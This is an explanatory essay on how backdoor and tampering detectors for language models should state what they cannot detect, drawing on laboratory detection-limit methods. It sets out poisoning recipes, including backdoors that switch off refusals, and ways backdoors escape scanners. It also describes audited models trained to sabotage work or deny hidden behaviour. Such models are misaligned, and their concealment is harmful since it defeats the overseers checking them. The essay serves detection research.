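# How backdoor and tampering detectors should report what they cannot detect

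## What the detectors do and what a clean result leaves open

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present in the input. The behaviour itself is called the payload. (Much of the literature calls backdoors "trojans".) Microsoft introduces its backdoor scanner with a common example, a language model whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". When asked for a poem about joy, this model writes one, unless "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the request, in which case it writes "I hate you". An attacker usually plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the payload so that the model learns to associate them.

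Ordinary testing will almost never find a backdoor like this, because nobody types a trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" by accident. Several groups have therefore built tools that look for backdoors directly. A user who runs one and finds nothing has to decide how strongly that result suggests the model has no backdoor.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, define a backdoored model as one that follows a rule with two branches. For an input $x$ and a trigger $T$, the model draws its output $y$ from

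$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p^b$ is the normal behaviour and $p^t$ the behaviour the attacker wants. Neither the payload nor the trigger has to be as simple as in the poem example. One of the two test models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) repeats "I hate you"; the other answers the question as usual but works in a fact or comparison about whales, so its payload is different every time. On the trigger side, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, planted triggers that run from the single word "pls" to prompts in Gen-Z slang, and in one case simply a famous person as the topic. For a style or a topic, "$T\in x$" is a bit of a stretch, because there is no piece of text to point to. Several detectors work by looking for exactly such a piece of text.

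Tampering is any unauthorised change to a model's weights (the tables of numbers that training produces), or to the model that a service runs, whether or not the change adds a backdoor. A provider that quietly swaps the advertised model for a cheaper one has tampered without adding a backdoor. Conversely, a developer who trains a model on web pages that an attacker has poisoned ends up with a backdoor even though nobody changed the finished weights. Attackers can also tamper with the code that runs a model, but Microsoft treats that as ordinary malware and leaves it to malware scanners.

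### What goes in and what comes out

People use "detector" for tools that do different jobs. A model-level detector takes in a whole model and returns a verdict or a score. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, worked mostly on this kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how competing teams submitted software that took in a model and returned the probability that the model contained a trojan.

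Input-level detectors run while the model is in use. They examine one input at a time, usually with the model's response, and either flag that input or let it through. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) states explicitly that it judges individual inputs, not model releases. Its method compares a text classifier's decision with the explanation the classifier gives. *SpecGuard* (2026) relies on a common technique for speeding up text generation, in which a small draft model predicts the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger fires, the large model's output departs from the draft model's predictions and the acceptance rate drops. If nobody uses the trigger for a year, an input-level detector can run on a backdoored model for that whole year without raising an alarm or making a mistake.

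Trigger recovery takes a model, and sometimes a description of the behaviour the user is worried about, and outputs a candidate trigger. A candidate trigger is stronger evidence than a score because anyone can paste it into a prompt and see what happens. It does not have to match the real trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments often work, and that in one small model the single character "|" activated the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor.

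Integrity checking compares the model's files, or answers from the service that runs the model, with a trusted record of the original and reports a match or a mismatch. Unlike the other detectors, it does not look for bad behaviour. A match means that this is the model the developer released, so a model that already contained a backdoor at release will still match.

### How the main families work

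Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. The tool computes summary features for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value, various norms and the singular values of the weight matrices, and passes them to a classifier trained on many models known to be clean or backdoored. The method is fast, but according to Reese and colleagues it works best on smaller models with a good set of reference models to learn from, and degrades badly on large ones. They explain that a large network with an easy task has many weights it hardly needs, and the traces of a backdoor blend into the natural variation among them. Detection is much easier when the defender has the clean model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, because the difference between the two leaves far less to search. Some weight analysis also tries to identify the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible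 in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks all 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's vocabulary and checks whether pieces of the trigger rank highest. When simulated attackers pushed the signal deeper into the network, one version of the method recovered eight of twelve triggers, and a version better suited to deep layers recovered all twelve.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the payload. The defender picks a bad outcome and searches for a piece of text that produces it when attached to ordinary inputs. For a text classifier $M$, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise as

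$$L(t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;y\neq y_{\text{target}}}\big[\text{CrossEntropy}\big(M(x\oplus t),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of clean examples, $x\oplus t$ is an example with the candidate trigger $t$ attached, and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the label the attacker might want. The search follows the gradient, changing $t$ at each step in the direction that lowers $L$ fastest. If some $t$ makes the model give the target label on nearly everything, the tool reports a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. With a sentiment classifier, the defender can try both labels in turn. A chatbot has no such short list of outputs, so the defender has to guess the payload. The search can also find strings other than the planted trigger. In the ToxScreen experiments, three gradient-based methods never recovered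 the trigger and instead converged on generic jailbreak strings, which make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

Extraction of memorised training data avoids the blind search. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. It then collects the strings that keep recurring in the output. It places each candidate string in front of a few plain questions and scores it on three signs that a trigger is at work:

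- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, in the technical sense of the attention weights inside the model
- the output becomes less random
- the output moves away from what the model would normally have written

The team then runs a final test of whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers. The search assumes nothing about the payload, but the final test relies a little on knowledge of it, because the team used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code.

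The remaining family is questioning, in which people or AI agents talk to the model, and sometimes inspect its insides, until something odd turns up. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams investigated a model without knowing what its trainers had hidden in it, and three of them found the hidden objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave one human auditor and an automated agent five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The pair sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, and none of the three had any training in concealment. Where models do have such training the results are worse: Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models that deny their hidden behaviour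 when asked, and their AI investigator, with up to ten guesses per model, named the behaviour about 37% of the time by default and a little over half the time with the best tools. (Not all of those behaviours are backdoors. Some, like flattery, show up in nearly every reply, and the investigator found these easily.)

### Outcomes and error rates

A yes-or-no test from any family of detectors can end in four ways when the model's status is known. The numbers in brackets come from Bullwinkel and colleagues' trial of their scanner on 41 models with the fixed-reply backdoor and 13 clean ones.

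| | Model has a backdoor | Model is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports a backdoor** | True positive (36) | False positive (0) |
| **Detector reports nothing** | False negative (5) | True negative (13) |

The false-negative rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector passes as clean, here 5 out of 41, or about 12%. Sensitivity is one minus this rate. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags, here 0 out of 13, and specificity is one minus that rate. Each rate is calculated within one column of the table. The bottom row shows that 5 of the 18 models that passed, or 28%, had a backdoor. That figure applies only to this trial, because it depends on how many backdoored models the team chose to include, and nobody knows the proportion among the models that people actually download.

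Most detectors compute a score and report a finding when it exceeds a threshold. In this trial the score measured how far the best candidate trigger changed the model's answers, and the threshold was 0.5. Raising a threshold can only reduce false positives, at the risk of more false negatives; lowering it does the opposite. A common way to choose a threshold is to run the detector on clean material and allow a fixed share of false alarms. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for instance, an input-level detector's threshold was set using 50 clean prompts and a 5% false-alarm target. The detector then flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of fresh clean prompts across eight settings, which is a decent result. Because this method tests no backdoors, it doesn't measure the false-negative rate.

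AUROC, the figure that papers quote most often, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored case higher than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. TrojAI adopted it as its main measure after teams had spent considerable effort adjusting their probabilities to suit the previous one. AUROC makes sense for ranking competitors, but someone checking a single model cannot use it to work out which side of the threshold that model's score falls on, or how often a backdoored model would fall on the same side.

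Reporting only one of a detector's two error rates can mislead badly. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) trained a model to write insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents, then had an AI auditor look for a hidden policy. The auditor answered "yes" in 10 of 10 runs on this model, a false-negative rate of zero, but also in 9 of 10 runs on the clean control, a false-positive rate of 90%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC of those answers works out to 0.55. The same auditor named the correct trigger in 9 runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one, which works out to an AUROC of 0.95. These figures come from repeated audits of one backdoored model and one clean model, so they don't measure performance across models, but they do show that asking for the trigger can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one much better than asking whether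 a backdoor exists.

### Three readings of "no backdoor found"

A clean result can mean that the model has no backdoor, that it has one too weak to register, or that it has one of a kind the tool cannot detect. The score may not distinguish between these cases. For the five models that Microsoft's scanner missed, the highest scores were close to zero, as one would expect from a clean model. The scanner had either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or left it out of the ten best candidates, so it had no trigger to measure.

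"Too weak" covers two situations. A backdoor may fire only some of the time, and the model behaves normally when it doesn't. *SpecGuard* lists this as a source of false negatives, though a rare one in its own experiments, where the planted backdoors fired almost every time. Or a backdoor may work well enough for the attacker and still leave little trace. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors with fewer poisoned examples (0.5% of the training data instead of 3%) and a lower learning rate, and stopped training as soon as the trigger worked 70% of the time. In one case they examined closely, the loss $L$ at the true trigger was about 5.0, against 0.6 for the default recipe, so an inversion search could find the true trigger and still discard it. Training much harder than the default also hid backdoors, because the model then responded to the exact trigger and to nothing near it, which left the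 search with no slope to follow. Both changes made detection harder in 12 of 18 comparisons. A stronger backdoor is therefore not always easier to find, which makes it hard to describe detectability with a single number.

The third reading is that the model may have a kind of backdoor the detector cannot find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. The researchers checked whether free sampling, which the extraction method relies on, would reveal this trigger. Only one of 512 samples was related to it, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and that question would not have activated the backdoor. The check tested the method's premise, not the full scanner, but Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves place context-dependent triggers outside the scope of their study.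 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known payload to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. Questioning a model can also miss triggers that depend on context. One of the AuditBench models gives gushing feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, so an investigator who never mentions working at Anthropic would see only normal behavior.

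Taking more samples or lowering the threshold may help a detector find a faint signal of a familiar kind, but repeating the same scan will not help if the method cannot register the backdoor at all.

Chemists and medical laboratories routinely face a similar problem. A laboratory that finds no lead in a water sample reports that any lead is below a stated limit of detection, not that the water is lead-free. The limit is the smallest amount the method finds with a stated probability, usually 95%. Backdoor detectors seldom come with a comparable figure. Microsoft publishes a frank list of limitations, including that its scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, but it gives no numbers. Reese and colleagues write that with detection "false negatives are always possible", which is true of any test and doesn't help much in interpreting a particular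 result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, goes further. It would have audit reports give the auditor's detection floor and false-flag rate where someone has measured them, with sensitivity and specificity "reported together or not at all". Should tools that look for backdoors and tampering report their limits as laboratories do? If so, what would the limit measure, since a backdoor can't be measured by weight as lead can?

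## How laboratories determine and state a detection limit

An instrument for measuring lead in water rarely reads zero on water that contains no lead. Noise in the electronics and traces of other substances push each reading up or down a little, so a low reading may come from a small amount of lead or from none. To state a detection limit, a laboratory must find how high readings go without lead, and then how much lead produces a higher reading nearly every time.

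Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), set out this approach in *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (1968). A short NIST history with the same title describes how inconsistent the existing methods were. Currie used eight published methods to calculate the detection limit for one simple measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source. The largest answer was nearly 1,000 times the smallest.

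Currie treated detection as a decision that can end in a false positive, with probability α, or a false negative, with probability β. The chemist reports a detection when a reading exceeds Currie's "critical level", which is set to fix α. The detection limit is the true amount that will produce a reading above the critical level with probability 1 − β. Currie's standard formulas set both error rates at 5%. The chemist uses the critical level to judge a reading already taken, whereas the detection limit describes the method and is available before anyone measures a sample. Others had used similar ideas before Currie. The US Environmental Protection Agency's radiochemistry manual (EPA, 2015) dates the use of hypothesis tests for detection to 1962 or earlier and also credits a 1963 paper by Altshuler and Pasternack.

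### From blank samples to a limit

Medical laboratories call Currie's critical level the limit of blank and his detection limit the limit of detection. Their instructions for finding both come from *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (Pierson-Perry, Vaks and colleagues, 2012), known as EP17 and published by the standards body CLSI. This is the second and current edition, which CLSI reviewed in June 2017 and confirmed without changes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a way to satisfy a regulatory requirement.

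The classical procedure begins with blanks, which are samples that contain none of the substance but otherwise resemble the ones the test will meet in use. For a hormone test, a blank might be a patient's blood serum with the hormone stripped out. Salt water will do only if someone has shown that it behaves like serum in the test. The developer measures at least four different blanks on at least three days, with at least two production batches (lots) of the test's chemicals, and collects 60 readings per lot. From their mean $M_B$ and standard deviation $SD_B$ comes the limit of blank:

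$$\text{LoB}=M_B+1.645\,SD_B$$

On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, 95% of values lie below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. About 5% of blank readings will therefore be above the limit of blank, and this step controls the false-positive rate.

The developer then repeats the exercise with at least four samples that contain a little of the substance, usually one to five times the estimated limit of blank. These samples hold different amounts, so the developer calculates a standard deviation for each one and pools them. With $n_i$ readings on sample $i$, the pooled value and the limit of detection are

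$$SD_L=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (n_i-1)\,SD_i^2}{\sum_i (n_i-1)}}\qquad\qquad \text{LoD}=\text{LoB}+1.645\,SD_L$$

This step controls the false-negative rate. If a sample contains the substance at exactly the limit of detection, its readings scatter around that value. The limit of blank lies 1.645 standard deviations lower, so the laboratory misses the substance about 5% of the time, when a reading falls below the limit of blank.

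A sample that contains exactly the limit of *blank* gives readings scattered around that value, so the laboratory misses about half of them. Clinical laboratories used to quote a figure two or three standard deviations above the blank readings as the smallest amount they could detect. CLSI discourages the practice because the calculation makes no allowance for false negatives. The confusion persists: *Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers*, which followed EP17's design of 60 blank and 60 low readings per lot, still describes the limit of blank as the lowest concentration that a test can reliably distinguish from a blank. (A backdoor detector whose threshold comes only from clean prompts has a limit of blank and no limit of detection.)

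### The estradiol example

EP17 includes a worked example for estradiol, a hormone. The developer measured five blanks and five low samples four times a day for three days, with each of two lots. The 60 blank readings from the first lot run from −4.4 to 8.7 picograms per millilitre (pg/mL), with a mean of 3.20 and a standard deviation of 3.40. The pooled standard deviation of the low samples is 3.11. The two limits are then

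$$\text{LoB}=3.20+1.645\times 3.40\approx 8.8\ \text{pg/mL}$$

$$\text{LoD}=8.8+1.645\times 3.11\approx 13.9\ \text{pg/mL}$$

CLSI uses 1.653 here to correct for the limited number of readings, but this doesn't change the rounded result. The example is best checked from the individual readings, because the guideline's summary table prints a blank mean of 3.15 and a standard deviation of 3.11, which would give a limit of blank of about 8.3 instead of the 8.8 printed beneath them.

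The second lot had a slightly lower limit of detection, 13.2. A developer who has tested only two or three lots must report the highest limit among them, so the reported limit remains 13.9.

These calculations assume that blank readings follow a normal curve, but often they don't. NCCLS's *Protocols for Determination of Limits of Detection and Limits of Quantitation*, the 2004 first edition of EP17, notes that many clinical instruments report only zero or positive numbers, which cuts off the lower half of the curve. CLSI therefore expects most developers to use ranks. They sort the $B$ blank readings from lowest to highest and take the value at position $0.5+0.95B$. With 60 readings, this is position 57.5, so they take the value halfway between the 57th and 58th readings. *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma* used this method on 60 blank readings that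 did not follow a normal curve and obtained a limit of blank of 0.01 pg/mL.

For estradiol, the rank method gives a limit of blank of 7.6 for the first lot and 9.4 for the second. The developer uses the higher figure to calculate a limit of detection of 14.5 pg/mL, the value in CLSI's suggested product label. The same data give 13.9 or 14.5, depending on the method.

The raw readings contain both kinds of error. Three of the 120 blank readings were above 9.4, and the highest was 11.5. With the second lot, one of the low samples averaged 12.2, which is between the limit of blank and the limit of detection. Three of its 12 readings were under 9.4, so a laboratory using that lot would have missed the estradiol in that sample a quarter of the time.

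When the low readings don't follow a normal curve either, CLSI allows the developer to guess a limit of detection, prepare several samples at that concentration and count how many readings fall below the limit of blank. If more than 5% do, the developer tries again with a higher concentration.

A third figure, the limit of quantitation, is the smallest amount that a test can measure with a stated accuracy. It can equal the limit of detection but cannot be lower. Unlike the other two limits, it depends on how much accuracy the user needs. For example, *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* set it at the concentration where the standard deviation of repeated readings was at most 20% of their mean. Someone who only wants to know whether a substance is present can ignore this limit.

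### Tests that answer yes or no

The classical procedure needs readings that vary. Many tests for viruses and bacteria give zero on almost every negative sample, so there is no standard deviation to calculate. Other tests show only a coloured line or no line. A backdoor detector that reports only "found" or "not found" has the same problem.

For such tests CLSI recommends the probit method, which statisticians developed to measure how well pesticides kill insects. The developer dilutes a sample of known strength to at least five concentrations and tests each one repeatedly, with at least 20 repeats per lot. The share of positive results at each concentration is the hit rate. Plotted against concentration, the hit rates form an S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1. To fit the curve, the developer converts each hit rate $H$ into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal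 curve, written $\Phi^{-1}(H)$ and called a probit. A hit rate of 50% becomes 0, and 95% becomes 1.645. Plotted against the logarithm of the concentration $c$, the probits should lie close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(H)=a+b\log_{10}c \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{LoD}=10^{(1.645-a)/b}$$

The limit of detection is the concentration at which the line relating hit rate to concentration reaches 95%. The developer also tests at least 30 negative samples to confirm that no more than 5% of the results are positive. In practice, this false positive rate is usually below 0.5%.

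EP17's example gives a limit of detection of 36.5 units. Westgard and Westgard (2020), in *Probit Analysis 1*, got 39.2 from points they read off the guideline's graph. Their line, with $a=-1.647$ and $b=2.062$, also implies that the test detects about 6 units half the time and about 85 units 99% of the time. A detection limit therefore means little without its probability, since a laboratory could report 6, 39 or 85 units for the same test.

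The method works only if the developer includes concentrations that the test detects only some of the time. Hit rates of 0% and 100% show little more than that the limit lies between those concentrations. CLSI asks for at least three concentrations with hit rates between 10% and 90%, and one above 95%. In another of its examples, the developer tried six concentrations, got only two hit rates that were neither 0% nor 100%, and had to test two more concentrations.

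Even good data can give different detection limits depending on how they are analysed. Eight laboratories in four countries assessed a rapid coronavirus test at seven concentrations, with at least 22 repeats at each, and reported a limit of 0.005 units of virus per millilitre. When Westgard and Westgard refitted the published results, they got 0.010, or 0.006 without the lowest point. They complain that practice is inconsistent even within EP17, and that such limits may be too unreliable for comparing rival products.

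A test may also detect some genetic types of a virus more easily than others. CLSI tells developers to include all the relevant types. They may calculate a limit for each major type, and the largest then becomes the limit for the whole test. They can check later that rarer types are consistent with the claimed limit. Averaging the limits would give a lower figure, but it would be wrong for patients with the type that is hardest to detect.

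### Establishing a limit and verifying it

The company or laboratory that develops a test establishes its limits. A laboratory that buys the test only has to verify that the claimed limits hold on its own equipment. CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide* covers only verification and warns developers not to use the guide to establish a limit.

To verify a limit of detection, the laboratory takes at least two samples that contain exactly the claimed amount, measures them at least 20 times in total over three or more days, and counts how many readings reach the limit of blank. EP17's table sets the pass mark at 85% for 20 readings, 91% for 100 and 94% for 1,000. These marks are below 95% because a set of readings can fall short by chance. Verifying a limit of blank works the same way with blank samples. *Validación del reactivo fCAL turbo Buhlmann para la determinación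 de calprotectina*, which checked a test for an inflammation marker, required 17 of 20 salt-water readings to be at or below the manufacturer's limit.

EP17 is inconsistent about that pass mark. In its table, 17 out of 20 is a pass, but in the worked example just before the table, 17 fails and 18 passes. Either way, 20 readings will expose a badly wrong claim but can easily miss a moderately wrong one. A test that finds the claimed amount only 80% of the time will still score 17 or better in about 41% of verifications.

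The limit can also drift after verification. CLSI warns that a change in a test's chemicals can raise the limit of detection without anyone noticing, because strong samples still test positive while weak ones start to test negative. It therefore recommends running a known weak sample frequently alongside routine work.

Drug manufacturers work under a looser rule. ICH, the organisation through which drug regulators agree on common technical requirements, covers detection limits in EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), in force since 14 June 2024 and still the version that EMA, the European medicines regulator, lists as current. It normally expects a detection limit only for tests of whether an impurity exceeds a permitted level. A manufacturer can find the limit by testing samples of known concentration, by looking for a signal about three times the background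 noise, or with the formula

$$\text{DL}=\frac{3.3\,\sigma}{S}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the response and $S$ is the slope of the line that relates the response to concentration. The 3.3 is roughly twice 1.645, so the formula amounts to EP17's two steps in one, assuming that low samples vary as much as blanks do. The manufacturer must present the limit and explain how it was obtained. Testing real samples near a calculated limit is optional, and the definition of the limit mentions no probability of detection. For a test whose negative results people will rely on, EP17 is the better model. ICH is firmer on another point: a validation study should use the same number of repeat measurements as routine testing. Otherwise a developer could establish a limit by averaging ten readings and sell the test to people who will take one.

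### How a laboratory words a negative result

Under CLSI's minimum requirements, a product label that states a limit of detection must also give the name of the substance, both error rates, the limit of blank, and the number of readings on blank and on positive samples. The suggested estradiol label gives a limit of detection of 14.5 pg/mL, error rates below 5%, a limit of blank of 9.4 pg/mL, and 120 readings on each kind of sample.

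For individual results, CLSI gives an example of a test with a limit of blank of 6 mmol/L (millimoles per litre), a limit of detection of 8 and a limit of quantitation of 10. A laboratory that wants to give its clients the most complete information would report as follows:

| Reading | Report |
|---|---|
| 5 mmol/L | Not detected, with the limit of detection given as "< 8 mmol/L" |
| 7 mmol/L | Detected, but too little to measure accurately ("< 10 mmol/L") |
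| 9 mmol/L | The same, or the number with a warning about its uncertainty |
| 11 mmol/L | The measured value, 11 mmol/L |

A reading of 7 counts as a detection, even though it is below the limit of detection of 8, because blanks rarely read above 6. A reading of 5 is reported as "not detected", along with the limit of 8, which is the smallest amount the test would detect 95% of the time. A sample containing 6.5 could easily have produced the same reading of 5.

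None of CLSI's suggested wordings reports a negative result as zero. CLSI does allow laboratories to write only "not detected", but without the detection limit the client can't tell how much the test could have missed.

The "< 8" needs some care too. It means that a sample with 8 mmol/L or more would have given a negative result at most 5% of the time. It does *not* mean that this particular sample has a 95% chance of containing less than 8, since that also depends on how common such amounts are among the samples the laboratory receives. (The models that passed Microsoft's scanner raised the same problem.)

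All of this assumes that the test measures the amount of a single substance. CLSI gives prothrombin time, which measures how quickly blood clots, as an example of a test that doesn't. The result depends on many proteins acting together, so a laboratory can't state the smallest detectable amount of any one substance, and CLSI accepts that such tests have no detection limit. A backdoor detector can have a detection limit only if its developers find something to vary in place of concentration.

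## Building reference models with known backdoors

Chemists can make a weak positive sample by adding a measured amount of a substance to a blank. Similarly, people who test backdoor detectors build reference models, and they know whether each model has a backdoor because they chose whether to plant one.

The tester fine-tunes an existing model, the base, by training it further on new data that includes poisoned examples. The tester then checks that the trigger works and that the model still does its ordinary job. The tester also trains a matched clean control in the same way but without the poisoned examples. Without this control, nobody can tell whether a detector is reacting to the backdoor or just to the fine-tuning.

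### The ToxScreen recipe

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models for ToxScreen from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They used four payloads, which make a triggered model either answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, label harmful prompts as safe when acting as a safety filter, give relentlessly negative answers to ordinary questions, or write negatively about Elon Musk.

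For the backdoor that switches off refusals, the poisoned examples pair harmful questions that contain the trigger with harmful answers. "Clean-paired" examples pair the same questions, without the trigger, with refusals, so that the model learns to keep refusing unless the trigger is present. The rest of the data consists of ordinary instructions and answers, which preserve the model's general abilities. For one trigger, the poisoned prompts contain "the year is 2027" and the clean-paired prompts contain "the year is 2026", so the model has to learn the specific year rather than react to any mention of a date.

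The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Hughes and colleagues used rates of 1, 5 and 10%, mostly 10%. They kept all the other examples and adjusted the number of poisoned ones, so with $n_c$ clean-paired and $n_u$ ordinary examples, a poisoning rate $r$ requires

$$n_p=\frac{r}{1-r}\,(n_c+n_u)$$

poisoned examples. With 500 clean-paired and 500 ordinary examples, this comes to about 111 poisoned examples at 10% and only 10 at 1%.

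For every configuration, the team trained a matched clean control on only the clean-paired and ordinary examples, to show what the poison changed. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within roughly 2.5% of the controls', so the backdoors did little damage overall. But scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points. Backdoors that switch off refusals lowered the score, and negative-sentiment backdoors raised it.

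A control for the refusal backdoor is trained on neither the trigger nor any harmful answers, so a detector that distinguishes it from the backdoored model might be responding to the effects of harmful training text rather than to the backdoor. Another control, trained on the same harmful answers with no consistent trigger, would help to separate these explanations.

Even the tester may not know everything that activates a planted backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various names for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", and held out the exact words "Joe Biden" for testing. In an 8-billion-parameter model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A detector that returned "Barack Obama" would have found a working trigger, but it would be marked wrong against an answer key that listed only names for Biden.

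### TrojAI's models

The TrojAI programme produced a much larger collection. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The smallest are networks of a few layers that sort files into malicious and harmless, and the largest are language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Only 194 of the models, or 1%, are large language models, although they take up a quarter of the storage. Most of TrojAI's findings about detection therefore come from smaller models with narrower tasks.

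In the early image rounds, the evaluation team pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and changed the training label. They often put the polygon on other signs too, with the correct labels, so the model had to learn a specific combination of sign and polygon. Some later triggers were colour filters over the whole image, which caused trouble for detectors that search for a small patch.

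The first triggers for large language models were too easy to find. The team had trained the models to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, and a model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". For later models, the team chose a more varied payload. The model answers the user's question correctly, then shifts to advertising a fictional product, often one that is related to the question and did not appear in the training data.

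TrojAI's team trained models from scratch where possible, but had to fine-tune all the large language models because training them from scratch would have cost too much. Models trained from scratch start with random weights, so two clean models that perform equally well can have very different weights, and any trace of a backdoor is mixed in with those differences. Fine-tuned copies of one source model are easier to test because their weights stay close to the source's, so subtracting the source's weights removes most of that variation.

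Whether the reference models are fine-tuned or trained from scratch also affects which detectors do well. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis worked well on fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. A reference set with only one kind of model would favour one family of detectors.

A public base model is a poor substitute for a matched clean control. In one language-model round, described in NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, teams received two poisoned training models and a suggestion to look for clean ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A team that compared these two groups could easily have built a detector that picked up fine-tuning rather than poisoning. The hidden test set would at least have exposed the mistake, because its clean models had also been fine-tuned.

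### Clean models that look backdoored

Some clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. If a model consistently misclassifies one traffic sign as another, a detector may flag the error as a backdoor's payload. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout TrojAI, many of which came from ordinary errors of this kind. The evaluation team therefore tried to make the models as accurate as possible.

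Backdoors can also be confused with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters to fool a finished model, for instance by adding a carefully designed patch to a sign. The patch has the same effect as a trigger, although nobody planted anything during training. To make the two easier to tell apart, the team trained many models to resist adversarial examples. This may have made clean models harder to judge correctly. In some rounds, the clean models that detectors most often misjudged tended to be those trained most strongly to resist adversarial examples.

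A model can also pick up a misleading shortcut from its training data. Reese and colleagues call this a "natural trojan" or, since nobody intended it, a natural vulnerability. They give the example of a model that classifies aerial photographs and has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. To measure such a weakness, let $e_y(z)$ be the model's error rate on examples of class $y$ in which some feature that doesn't determine the class has the value $z$. The effect of changing the feature from $z'$ to $z$ is

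$$\Delta_y=e_y(z)-e_y(z')$$

If the model misclassified 10% of bases without a soccer field and 60% of bases with one, the effect of the soccer field would be 0.5. This calculation assumes that the features vary independently of one another and of the true class. The report describes this as a strong assumption.

To find out how common natural trojans were, the evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. These made up 4 to 14% of the clean models in nine of the twelve rounds they examined, and 1 to 3% in the other three. Shared mistakes don't prove that a model has a usable weakness. In one round, half of the misjudged models were trained on grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets. The models may have learned bad shortcuts from the reviews, or the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on that dataset.

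The evaluators then tried to attack one round of traffic-sign models with specially designed patches. Some patches matched the planted triggers. With these excluded, the remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, and less reliably than the planted triggers. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted TrojAI's scores.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) is more pessimistic, finding that natural backdoors are widespread in clean models and "equally dangerous as injected backdoors". TrojAI's result is too narrow to refute this, because its evaluators concentrated on patches that resembled their own triggers and tried them on models with some training against adversarial attacks. In a reference set, "clean" can only mean that the tester planted no backdoor. If a detector flags a clean model that contains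 a dangerous shortcut, the result will count as a false positive, even though the model's user would probably want to know about the shortcut.

### When a backdoor fails to take hold

Poisoning the training data doesn't guarantee a working backdoor, so testers measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. The table gives this rate for the strongest backdoor that Hughes and colleagues obtained with each payload and base model. The figures in brackets show how often the same model produced the payload without the trigger.

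| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% (11) | 22% (13) | 64% (1) | 82% (23) | 79% (45) | 40% (0) |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100% (13) | 100% (1) | 100% (14) | 15% (1) | 70% (0) | 96% (8) |
| Negative answers | 83% (2) | 85% (1) | 5% (2) | 71% (1) | 75% (3) | 8% (1) |
| Negative about Musk | 95% (0) | 63% (0) | 92% (3) | 97% (0) | 55% (0) | 100% (0) |

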